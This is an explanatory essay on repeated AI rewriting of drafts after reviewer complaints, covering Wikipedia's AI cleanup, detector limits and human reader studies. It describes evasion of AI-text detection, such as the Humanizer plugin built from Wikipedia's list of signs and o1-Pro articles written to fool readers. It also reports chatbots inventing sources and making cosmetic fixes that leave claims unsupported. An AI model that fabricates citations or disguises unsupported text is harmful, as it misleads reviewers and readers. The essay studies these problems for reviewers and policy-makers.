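# Repeated AI rewriting of text, and what it means for reviewers and for rules that rely on detection

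## What repeated AI rewriting is and what reviewers object to

In repeated AI rewriting, a person has a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, revise a text over several rounds, each in response to a complaint about the previous version. The complaints usually come from someone reviewing the text. For example, a volunteer Wikipedia editor might decline a draft article because its sources do not support it, a journal referee might ask for a weaker conclusion, or a teacher might write "this sounds like a chatbot" in the margin. The submitter pastes the comments into the model, sends back the result, and repeats the process if the reviewer objects again. The reviewer may find nothing to object to in the final draft.

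Reviewers comment on drafts to get better ones, so a cleaner draft is not a problem in itself. But reviewers have also used clean writing to judge the writer. Wikipedia's editors traditionally decided how far to trust a newcomer by whether the prose was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Sage Ross, chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which brings students and academics to Wikipedia, said on a panel described in the organisation's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that plausible AI text breaks down those signals.

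A model can also supply the complaints. In 2025 Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales proposed using ChatGPT to give guidance on submitted drafts, and tried it on one. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal*, the reply got Wikipedia's policies wrong, suggested sources that do not exist and recommended press releases, which the policies prohibit. Revising the draft to follow that reply would have made it worse. Wikipedia's volunteer editors rejected the proposal.

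### Terms

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. For example, it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Instruction tuning is further training that turns this raw model into an assistant that answers questions. Without it, a model given a question may continue with more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

Instruction tuning also gives a model much of its recognisable style. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing traces that style to two causes. Prediction favours statistically likely phrases over unusual facts, and training on human feedback then pushes the output toward prose that most people find agreeable. In the page's example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", which replaces a specific fact with praise.

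A marker is a feature that is more common in AI writing than in human writing. One example is the remark that a person "maintains an active social media presence", which was relatively uncommon on Wikipedia before about 2024. People write such sentences too, so a marker makes it more likely that AI wrote a text but doesn't prove it.

A detector is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. For example, a teacher might paste in an essay and get the result "87% AI". A humanizer is a tool that rewrites AI text so that it reads like human writing or so that a detector classifies it as human. A student might put a chatbot's essay through a humanizer and get back the same argument in different sentences.

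Detectors make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags as AI. If it flags 2 of 100 essays that students wrote unaided, the rate is 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of AI texts that it fails to flag. If 30 of 100 chatbot essays pass as human, the rate is 30%.

### Three kinds of complaint

Reviewers' objections to AI drafts fall mostly under sourcing, synthesis and style. An invented encyclopedia paragraph about an invented town has all three faults:

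> The Ostrey footbridge opened in 1911 and replaced a ferry. According to the county bridge survey, it was the first iron footbridge in the district. The town's population doubled over the next twenty years as the bridge drew workers to the east bank. Today it stands as a testament to Ostrey's enduring spirit of innovation.

Suppose the county survey includes the opening date, the ferry, the material and the number of spans, but doesn't rank the district's bridges by age. Suppose also that the census confirms that the population doubled but contains nothing about a bridge.

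The sourcing complaint concerns the second sentence. The survey exists and covers this very bridge, yet it does not support the claim. Wikipedia's editors call this failed verification, and real cases can be further off the mark. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report on Wikipedia's AI cleanup volunteers, describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* with AI-written passages that cited German and French works. The works were real, but they were off the subject, and the French one dealt with a different organism. Ross sees this as the characteristic weakness of current models: they can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, Wiki Education reports, but usually fail at linking a particular claim to a particular source. To answer the complaint properly, someone or something has to go back to the survey:

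> The Ostrey footbridge opened in 1911 and replaced a ferry. The county bridge survey lists it as an iron bridge of three spans. The town's population doubled over the next twenty years as the bridge drew workers to the east bank. Today it stands as a testament to Ostrey's enduring spirit of innovation.

A model could instead make an easier change, from "the first iron footbridge" to "one of the earliest iron footbridges", which sounds more careful but has no more support than before.

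Synthesis, in Wikipedia's sense, means combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, an editor may not combine A from one source with B from another to imply C unless a reliable source has already published that argument about the topic. The policy's example is a sentence that pairs the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace with the 160 wars since its founding. Joining the two facts with "but" implies that the UN has failed, while joining them with "and" and writing "only 160 wars" implies that it has done rather well. Both facts may have good sources, but the conclusion comes entirely from the wording.

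In the Ostrey paragraph the joining word is "as". The survey supports the bridge and the census supports the population, but neither connects the two. A model might cut the clause about workers and keep the doubled population. That would not fully meet the complaint, because the policy also covers conclusions that a text merely implies, and a reader who finds population growth in a paragraph about a bridge will suppose that the bridge had something to do with it. The submitter can look for a historian who has published the argument, or drop the sentence:

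> The Ostrey footbridge opened in 1911 and replaced a ferry. The county bridge survey lists it as an iron bridge of three spans. Today it stands as a testament to Ostrey's enduring spirit of innovation.

The style complaint is about inflated or formulaic wording, and here it falls on the last sentence. Deleting that sentence leaves this:

> The Ostrey footbridge opened in 1911 and replaced a ferry. The county bridge survey lists it as an iron bridge of three spans.

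The paragraph is now short, plain and correct. Anyone with the survey open could have written it.

A single sentence can draw more than one of these complaints. Remarks about a subject's significance may look like a matter of taste, but on Wikipedia they are usually synthesis or unattributed opinion, according to its advice page on signs of AI writing. Chatbots that can search the web may also attribute such a remark to a named source, whether or not the source contains anything close to it. The "testament" sentence could therefore draw all three complaints. If the reviewer mentions only the tone, the next version may read "The bridge remains an important part of the town's history", which is more restrained but still unsupported.

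The complaints also take different amounts of work to make. A reviewer can object to style after reading the page once. She has to open the cited work to object to sourcing, and read every source behind the passage to be sure of synthesis. A hurried reviewer will therefore tend to comment on style, which leaves the factual faults uncorrected.

### Origin and quality

A reviewer of such a text has to judge whether AI wrote it and whether it is any good, and can get one right without the other. A reviewer who checks the final Ostrey paragraph against the survey can fully settle whether it is good, but has almost no evidence of whether AI wrote it. With the opening version, a reviewer who knows the markers might guess correctly that a chatbot wrote it and strike out the last sentence, but still let through the false claim about the first iron footbridge. People also write unsupported sentences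 without AI, and a reviewer who looks only for AI will let those through too.

Wiki Education used AI detection to choose text to check for accuracy. Ross ran every new article created through the organisation's work since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial detector. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the organisation's review of 2025, reports that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, about 6%, and none from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. About half the staff then spent a month of that summer checking flagged text for accuracy. The organisation did not regard AI use as necessarily a problem if the content was sound.

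In practice the two questions seem related. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College and uses Pangram through the same programme, told the Wiki Education panel that he could always find some way a flagged text failed Wikipedia's standard of verifiability. That is a strong association, but it is one teacher's account and covers only flagged work, so it doesn't show how often unflagged student work would fail an equally close reading.

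People sometimes keep arguing about a text after they agree that AI was used to write it. In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount in *IdeaLens* that he replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the piece, saying it gave the author's original argument and genuine opinion. His defence depends on who had the ideas, not who chose the words, and he offered no drafts or chat logs to support it. Whether the op-ed's claims were true does not depend on who had the ideas or who chose the words.

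### From generated to polished text

Even the narrower question of whether AI wrote the words has no clear answer for many texts. At one extreme, a model generates the whole text from a short request. In other cases, a person edits an AI draft or a model polishes a person's draft.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as AI-generated text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) compares several published definitions. One from 2023 covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", so a letter whose grammar a model has corrected would count. Another, from 2025, covers content that language models generate, which would presumably exclude the same letter. In *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), an audit of humanizers, the question of who produced a text had two possible answers. One was a human author, with no model generating or rewriting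 the text. The other was a model, including cases where an AI tool rewrote an AI draft. A human draft that a model has rewritten fits neither. Several research groups have added a third class for edited or mixed text, as *MixDetect* (2026) notes, but that class covers everything from a grammar correction to a substantial rewrite.

When a person edits an AI draft, the text can take on some of that person's style and still resemble machine writing, so the result depends on which of the two is measured. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an experiment by Baumler and colleagues with 81 participants. Editing moved the text toward the participant's own style by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate shift. Yet the edited text remained much closer to the model's style than to what the same person wrote unaided (a gap of 1.43), and the edited texts were also more alike.

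When people write with a model, the text can also switch between human and AI writing every few sentences. In almost half of 1,445 such texts, the source changed after three sentences or fewer on average. A single label for a text like this doesn't show how much the person or the model wrote.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared human texts, human drafts edited by AI, and AI-generated texts on 14 measures of style. The edited texts stayed close to their human originals, and a classifier that used these measures to sort texts into the three groups mistook edited text for human far more often than for generated. EditLens, a detector built to recognise editing, works from the raw text instead, and it separated edited from human writing much better. The editing had therefore left traces, but mostly in features that the 14 measures do not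 cover.

Two detectors with different targets can therefore give different results for the same document even when both work correctly. Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to identify who had the ideas, using an outline of the document's content without its wording. They compared it with version 4 of Pangram, which evaluates the prose.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram 4 | Flagged by IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|
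| Human essays after minor AI corrections | 54.6% | 0.5% |
| Human essays after an AI rewrite that kept the content | 94.3% | 2.6% |
| AI text written from a full human outline | 92.4% | 6.8% |
| Stories that people wrote from an AI outline | 8.0% | 68.0% |

The last row rests on only 50 stories, by 17 computer science students and faculty. Pangram's scale also has a middle label, "AI-assisted", which the comparison had to count as either human or AI. The first row still matters to anyone who writes a rule, because more than half of those essays were flagged although their writers had accepted only minor corrections. Whether Rajendhran and colleagues should count those flags as errors depends on what "AI-written" means.

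Asking the author does not remove the ambiguity. In *An Update On How I Use AI To Help With Techdirt*, Masnick (2026) says he writes his articles himself and has an AI tool suggest improvements, some of which he ignores. He tried a five-tier scale meant to replace the blunt question "did you use AI on that?" and scored a "one", the tier for automation. He called the result technically accurate but said it revealed very little about how he works.

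Repeated rewriting can start anywhere in this range. One submitter writes a paragraph herself and has a model polish it through five rounds of comments, while another starts with a generated paragraph and does the same. The reviewer shapes both results by deciding which claims to remove. Some rules still depend on the starting point. English Wikipedia, for example, bans AI-written article text but exempts people who use a model to copyedit their own writing. If both submitters end up with the two plain sentences about the Ostrey footbridge, the second has broken that rule, but the first may not have.

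## Why correcting the objections removes evidence of AI authorship

A reviewer who sees only the two final sentences about the Ostrey footbridge cannot tell which submitter started from a generated paragraph. The first drafts would have helped, because a line about an "enduring spirit of innovation" is a reason to suspect AI. Each correction improved the text and removed one such reason. The more strongly a marker suggested AI authorship, the more evidence its correction removes.

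### How much a marker proves

A marker's strength as evidence of AI authorship is its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears in AI text divided by how often it appears in human text. Before reading, a reviewer estimates the odds that AI wrote the text. She then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of each marker she finds.

Suppose AI wrote about one in six of the drafts that reach a Wikipedia editor, so the odds that AI wrote any given one are 1 to 5. She finds three markers in a draft, each three times as common in AI text as in human text. If the markers are independent, the odds become 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 to 5, or 27 to 5, and the probability that AI wrote the draft is 27/32, or 84%. She objects to two of the markers, and the submitter has a model remove them. A second editor, who sees only the new draft, finds one marker. He therefore puts the odds at 3 to 5, a probability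 of 38%, although AI has now done more of the writing.

He might go lower still, because a missing marker is also evidence. If each marker appears in 30% of AI texts and 10% of human texts, then 70% of AI texts and 90% of human texts lack it, and each absence multiplies the odds by 7/9. Two absences bring the probability down to 27%. This adjustment is sound for unrevised drafts, but here the markers are missing only because the first editor objected to them, so their absence misleads him. She saw the markers, and her estimate should stay at 84% even if later versions have none. A reviewer who keeps the first draft therefore has more evidence about authorship than one who receives only the last.

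Ordinary markers of AI writing, however many, cannot make AI authorship certain. In *Who Wrote This?*, a mathematical essay on detection, Schnell (2026) shows that the probability of AI authorship reaches 100% only if a human could not have produced the text. He calls it audacious to claim this about ordinary prose.

The multiplication also assumes that the markers are independent, so that finding one makes the others no more likely, both among AI texts and among human texts. Markers with a common cause break this assumption. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces chatbots' frequent em dashes to training data full of Markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings and bold type. If that is right, finding Markdown in a draft that also has em dashes adds little evidence of AI authorship. The paper's evidence includes a comparison of two versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ten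 essay topics. The raw version produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words and 28 Markdown features, while the instruction-tuned version produced no em dashes and 5 Markdown features. Both fell, as a common cause would predict, but four em dashes from one model are weak evidence.

If two of the editor's three markers always occur together, they count as one, and the odds are 9 to 5 (64%) instead of 27 to 5. If all three always occur together, the odds are 3 to 5, the same as for a single marker. Human habits can link markers too. A publicist who has spent years writing press releases may use promotional adjectives and grand claims of importance in the same paragraph.

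The ratio for a single marker also varies by genre. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the grammar of several model families with human writing across genres. All the models used longer words than people did in every genre. Nearly all used more nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "establishment") and more present participle clauses (such as "marking a new era"), but the Qwen models did not in creative writing. In academic writing, though not in every genre, all the models also used more split infinitives. A reviewer who learned these markers from academic papers may therefore misjudge their weight in a short story. Detection software has a similar weakness. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that many detectors rely on style cues specific to one dataset.

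### What survives the complaints

When a reviewer objects to a feature of the text, the AI removes it from the next draft. After several rounds, the only features left are ones that no reviewer objected to. The final draft may look human to the reviewer because of this selection effect, since she has already had the AI remove everything that didn't look human to her.

Human writers revise in response to the same comments. If an editor tells everyone to cut "stands as a testament to", the phrase disappears from both human and AI drafts, so it can no longer help anyone tell which accepted articles were written by AI. It may still work well as a marker in first drafts.

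Some features survive because reviewers don't know about them, and others because nobody could see them in a single text. Slightly longer words or slightly fewer past-tense verbs may show up in an average over hundreds of documents, but a referee is unlikely to object to them in one paper. Software can still respond to such differences, which would explain how EditLens could separate AI-edited from human writing when the 14 measures of style mostly could not.

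Precise feedback helps a model remove more of the evidence of AI authorship. "This sounds like a chatbot" doesn't identify what to change, but with a list of six phrases and an explanation of each, the model can remove all six. Reviewers should still be precise, because a writer who has done nothing wrong deserves to know what to fix, but any explanation that helps that writer is also available to people who use AI to rewrite their text.

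Features that detectors treat as signs of AI can appear in text written without it and disappear when AI edits the text, as a 2023 experiment shows. Schnell recounts that Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English exam essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, because the detectors had responded to predictable wording, which the edit removed. The detectors are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

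### How a list of signs became instructions

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that has been finding and repairing AI-generated Wikipedia articles since late 2023, published its list of signs of AI writing in August 2025, where anyone can copy it. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, an add-on for Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. Roth reports that Chen made it by feeding the volunteers' list to Claude (*This plugin uses Wikipedia’s AI-spotting guide*, 2026). The add-on covers 24 patterns of language and formatting, according to Open Source For You's *Claude Plugin Turns Wikipedia’s AI Tells Into Evasion Tools*. Chen wrote that it was "really handy" to have such a detailed list, because "you can just tell your LLM to… not do that".

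The volunteers had described what AI text tends to look like, and the add-on turned their description into rules for writing. The add-on deals only with style and, as Open Source For You notes, does not improve factual accuracy.

The add-on did not work well in one published trial. A Tech Brew reporter had Claude write about 50 words on how AI is changing industry, then ran the passage through the add-on (*AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder*, 2026). The result still sounded unnatural to the reporter, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, still rated it 100% AI. One short passage can't show how the tool performs in general, but it is a useful example of evidence that remains after the listed signs are removed. The original also consisted of vague statements with almost nothing to verify, and a change of style could not supply the missing facts. Tech Brew adds that if every chatbot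 avoids the same words and constructions, the avoidance may itself become a marker of AI writing.

Wikipedia's editors had foreseen part of the problem. Their advice page on signs of AI writing asks readers not to treat the signs as the faults to be fixed, because that "could just make detection harder". Excessive boldface and broken markup are easy to correct, but they can be signs of less visible and more serious problems. Even a well-meaning volunteer who tidies the formatting and adjectives of a suspicious article has the same effect as Chen's add-on, because the next editor then has less reason to check the sources.

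Keeping the list secret would make it harder for new volunteers to learn, and a submitter could still get much the same information from the comments on a rejected draft.

### Cosmetic and real repairs

A cosmetic repair rewords a sentence but leaves the fault that the reviewer should care about, or replaces it with another fault. A real repair removes the fault, usually by finding support for the claim or cutting it. Both remove the marker of AI authorship, so a reviewer who looks only for the marker can't tell which repair was made.

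Chen's add-on includes an example from a real Wikipedia article. In the original sentence, the Statistical Institute of Catalonia was founded in 1989, "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The improved version, published on skills.cat, keeps the date but replaces that phrase with the institute's purpose, which was to gather and publish the region's statistics "independently from Spain's national statistics office".

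The second version is plainer and more informative, and most readers would prefer it. But it adds two claims about the institute, one about its purpose and one that it would work independently of the national office. Neither follows from "a pivotal moment", so both need a source. The original passage mentions a shift toward "regional statistical independence" elsewhere, but that phrase also needs a source because it comes from the same questionable text.

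The institute's account of its own history supports some of this. Idescat, as the institute calls itself, lists producing and publishing official statistics among its objectives. It also describes administrative and financial autonomy and "professional independence". None of those terms means that it works independently of Spain's national statistics office, which is a claim about the relationship between two particular bodies. Someone who had opened the history could have written this instead:

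> The Catalan government created the Statistical Institute of Catalonia in December 1989. The institute took over most of the staff, resources and services of an earlier Catalan body, the Information and Documentation Consortium of Catalonia.

Unlike the other two, this version also tells the reader that Catalonia had its own official statistics service as early as 1934 and that the institute had direct predecessors. An editor would still want an independent source for any claim about the institute's importance, since the institute is describing itself.

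The cosmetic version is in one way riskier than the sentence it replaced. A reader can recognise "a pivotal moment" as empty praise and skip it. A specific statement about purpose and independence looks researched, so reviewers are less likely to question it and other writers are more likely to repeat it.

Invented references are even harder to fix with cosmetic changes. Suppose the Ostrey paragraph had cited a journal article about the ferry, and the reviewer reported that no such article exists. A model could invent another article with volume and page numbers, delete the reference and keep the claim, or cite a real book on a different subject. Each revision would remove the reference the reviewer objected to but leave the claim unsupported. The only honest repair is to find a real source that supports the claim, or to delete the claim if nobody can find one.

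Honestly correcting a paper's errors also removes evidence that AI wrote it. An invented reference is a much stronger sign of AI than a stock phrase, because people who write from sources have little reason to invent references. Replacing it with a real source removes the best evidence for a reviewer who must enforce a ban on AI text, though a reviewer who cares only about accuracy loses nothing.

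Real repairs also take much longer than cosmetic ones. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that in most of the articles Pangram flagged at Wiki Education, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. The staff moved recent articles back to drafting pages, cut others to a few lines and proposed some for deletion. They estimate that this took far longer than the original editors had spent writing. A submitter can use a model to produce a cosmetic revision in seconds, and it will usually pass unless a reviewer checks the sources.

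### A limit on what any detector can do

Removing markers makes AI text more like human text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed that the performance of even the best possible detector is limited by the total variation distance (TV) between the two, a measure of how different they are.

Schnell explains TV with two lotteries over all possible texts, one for human writing and one for AI writing. Each lottery gives every text some probability of being drawn. For each text, take the difference between its two probabilities and ignore the sign. TV is half the sum of these differences:

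TV = ½ Σ |P(text | human) − P(text | AI)|

If the lotteries are identical, TV is 0. If no text could come from both, TV is 1. In an invented world with only three kinds of text, the sum is short:

| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Ornate | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Eccentric | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so TV is half that sum, or 0.2. Only ornate texts are more common from AI than from humans. Flagging only those catches 50% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 30% of the human ones, and no other rule can have a wider gap than these 20 points. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states that, in general, the share of AI texts a detector catches exceeds its false-positive rate by at most TV.

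Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a limit on AUROC, a common score for detectors. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It equals the area under a curve that plots the share of AI texts caught against the false-positive rate. The curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal that represents guessing, and it can't go above 100%. The largest area that fits under those two ceilings is:

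AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The table also includes two larger distances and shows the largest share of AI texts a detector could catch while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The right-hand column matters more to someone who has to act on a result. Even with an AUROC of 0.875, a university that tolerates one false accusation per hundred innocent essays would miss about half of the AI essays or more. To catch 90% of them at that rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89. The figures are also upper limits, and even the best detector may fall short of them. In the three-kind example, the best detector has an AUROC of about 0.62, while the limit is 0.68.

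The formula applies to any two sources of text, including human drafts and AI drafts that have been through the same review. If correcting each round of objections removes a real difference between the two sources and adds no new one, the total variation distance (TV) between them falls, and so does the upper limit on detector performance. A better detector can get closer to that limit but can't raise it.

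### The reply: collect more text

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the formula but think people draw overly pessimistic conclusions from it. The low limit it sets on detection applies to a single text. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts, and small differences from human writing add up.

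In the three-kind world, for example, the best rule for judging a single text is wrong 40% of the time if human and AI texts are equally common. But suppose a reviewer has 100 texts from the same source. A human source would produce about 30 ornate texts and an AI source about 50. If she concludes that the source is AI whenever she counts more than 40, she will be wrong only about 2% of the time, even though each text is as ambiguous as before.

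Chakraborty and colleagues show that whenever TV is above zero, the best possible detector approaches perfection as the number of texts grows. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it. They make a similar argument for longer texts, and their experiments with GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama models fitted the theory.

Their basic calculation requires the texts to be independent and to come from the same source. A teacher with a term's worth of essays, or an editor with an account's full history, may come close to that. Five drafts of one article are not independent, because each repeats most of the one before. The calculation also fails if a student wrote some essays alone and others with a model, since the essays then have no single source. Schnell cautions that lengthening a document can't make the best possible detector worse but may not help much,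 and that without further assumptions nothing guarantees the error will shrink toward zero.

Schnell points out that the two papers are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when human and AI text become more similar, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe what more evidence can achieve while some difference remains. A journal referee with a single manuscript is usually in the first situation, while a platform that can examine a whole account is closer to the second.

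### What the limit does not show about current models

The formula shows how well a detector could do at a given distance, but not what the distance is for any real model. Nobody can calculate that directly because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models come closer to human writing, and tested this in two small experiments. One used artificial texts three tokens long, for which they could calculate TV exactly. The other compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with human text from the web, after sorting the model's whole vocabulary into five groups. TV fell as the models grew in both experiments. But sorting words into five groups hides most of what distinguishes one writer from another, and GPT-2 has no instruction tuning.

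That last difference could matter a great deal. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that current commercial detectors respond largely to traces of instruction tuning, more than to any fixed property of machine-written text. Larger models may imitate human writing better, but instruction tuning may also push their style away from it. An experiment with GPT-2 can't show which effect is stronger.

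The gap between human and AI writing can also narrow because people change how they write. Wikipedia's editors cite research indicating that people have begun to write and speak more like chatbots, while AI output has not become more like human writing. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap to keep narrowing but not to close completely.

The distance between human and AI text depends on which texts are compared. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth revision produce text from different distributions, and that a model's output changes with its version, its instructions and any later editing. For repeated rewriting, the relevant distance is between human drafts and AI drafts that have both satisfied the same reviewer. The experiments with artificial texts and GPT-2 did not measure that distance.

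## What human reviewers can tell by reading

If readers can reliably tell AI writing from human writing, the two still differ in some way. In published tests, readers' accuracy has ranged from chance to nearly perfect. Their experience with language models explains at least part of that range.

### Readers with and without experience

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or by AI. Half came from American publications such as *National Geographic* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each of these, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, so that readers could not use the topic as a clue. The readers were freelancers and native English speakers. They worked through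 batches of 60 articles in random order and gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a paragraph of explanation for each one, without being told which they had got wrong.

Four of the readers didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. In the first batch, where GPT-4o had written the AI articles, they flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five readers who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. The inexperienced readers were almost as confident, at 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

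The researchers found the first of the five in a pilot, where one reader who edited AI text every day far outperformed the others. They then recruited four people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well too. This suggests that experience matters, although five people is a small group, and people who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to take up such work.

The inexperienced readers' explanations show where they went wrong. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers knew which words the models overused. People make more grammatical mistakes than AI, but the inexperienced readers expected the opposite. They also attributed any neutral tone to AI, which would cause errors in reviewing an encyclopedia, where people are supposed to write neutrally.

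The five experienced readers went on to judge four more batches. The table compares their majority vote with the results of a single reader.

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught by majority vote | Caught by one reader, on average | Human articles one reader wrongly flagged, on average | Caught by the weakest reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 3% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 10% | 80% |
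| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 4% | 87% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 79% | 3% | 17% |
| o1-Pro, humanized | 100% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The vote was right about 299 of the 300 articles. It wrongly flagged none of the 150 human ones, though with a sample that size the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 2%. Professionals wrote and proofread the human articles, so the result may not apply to student essays or to people writing in a second language.

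Readers voting together can be more accurate than they are individually because they make different mistakes. One reader noticed names such as Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another checked whether the quotations sounded natural. Few journals or teachers can have five such readers check one text, so the figures for a single reader better reflect most reviewers' situation.

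Those figures are lower for o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, and one reader accounts for much of the drop. This reader had caught every Claude article but caught only 5 of o1-Pro's 30, and none of the humanized ones. The reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both.

### When the model knows what readers look for

The humanized batch is the part of the study closest to repeated rewriting. The researchers paid the five readers to write down their clues, compiled these into a guidebook, and had o1-Pro write articles meant to evade detection by someone using it. The majority vote still caught all 30 articles, but the readers were less sure and gave about 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating.

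The readers also relied less on vocabulary when judging the humanized articles. They mentioned it in 42% of their correct explanations, compared with 57% for o1-Pro's ordinary articles. The humanized articles named a wider range of people, including real people relevant to the topic, but used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human writers do, and the readers noticed.

Some of the readers' complaints would be hard to fix by instructing the model. Across all batches, 53% of explanations mentioned vocabulary, which a model can easily change, but 24% mentioned originality or the lack of it. Telling a model to be more creative may only produce a different clue. One reader picked out an o1-Pro article in which penguins "stand on their own flippers".

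A list of clues also can't replace skill in using them. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the guidebook and had it judge the articles, it caught only 1 of the 30 humanized ones. A person might learn more from the guidebook than a 2024 model did, but a new volunteer who has memorised a list of signs is unlikely to match someone with years of practice.

The experiment still differs from repeated rewriting. The model received general advice once, before it wrote anything, while a submitter passes on objections to particular sentences and comes back for more. To test repeated rewriting directly, researchers would have to take AI drafts and human drafts through several rounds of comments from the same reviewers, then show the final versions to experienced readers who had not seen the earlier ones. Russell and colleagues did not do this, so their results don't settle whether comments on a specific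 draft would remove the last clues or each new rewrite would add some.

### Why other studies found less

People are "notoriously bad" at telling human from AI text, according to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which cites two studies from 2025. Cheng and colleagues found that people did no better than chance. Fiedler and Döpke used excerpts from German theses, and their readers recognised 57% of the AI texts but wrongly flagged 36% of the human ones.

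One way to compare the studies is to subtract the share of human texts flagged from the share of AI texts flagged. Someone who guesses scores zero. The readers of the German theses scored 21 points. In Russell and colleagues' first batch, the inexperienced readers scored about 5 and the experienced ones 89. Both groups read the same articles, so neither the model nor the length of the texts can explain that difference. A group with one experienced reader in every five would score about the same as the thesis readers. A group with a poor average can therefore include a few very good readers, though this calculation doesn't show whether the thesis group did.

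The model that wrote the text matters too. One of the experienced readers had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary. This reader caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, and wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch as AI-written. Three other experienced readers had not used Claude either, but they caught at least 97% of its articles.

A short excerpt also gives a reader fewer clues than a whole article. The readers in Russell and colleagues' study often cited vague, optimistic conclusions as a sign of AI writing, but an excerpt from the middle of a thesis has no conclusion. Theses are also formal and neutral, a tone that misled the inexperienced readers of the American articles. The published recognition rates don't show how much each factor contributed.

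### How the signs changed from 2023 to 2026

Experience with one generation of models can go out of date. In an October 2026 interview with the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI who co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, described how the volunteers' methods had changed. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the interview, traces the project to December 2023. Several editors had noticed strange articles that shared concluding sections, phrases such as "stands as a testament", and sometimes a question about the subject's importance as a heading. To test their suspicion, they got ChatGPT to produce similar prose, Lebleu told 404 Media for *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*.

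By 2025 the signs were more structural. Le Fil IA gives as examples the overuse of groups of three and negative parallelism, in which a writer denies one description to offer a grander one. In November 2025 an opinion editor at The National (2025) wrote that submissions repeating "X isn't just Y—it's Z" in successive paragraphs were now arriving almost daily.

The periods overlap. One of Russell and colleagues' readers had already complained about both habits in an o1-Pro article. In an interview that New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried in September, Lebleu still named "rich cultural heritage" and "enduring legacy" as phrases the volunteers saw a lot. Reviewers should therefore keep looking for the old signs as they add new ones, especially since some people still use older models.

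As of October 2026, the advice page lists five signs as the most common in new AI text on Wikipedia, apart from unambiguous ones:

- Markdown formatting
- AI-written edit summaries, the short notes that explain a change to an article
- hedging remarks about which sources are available and how to use them
- vague statements of connection or association
- formulaic emphasis on sources and media coverage

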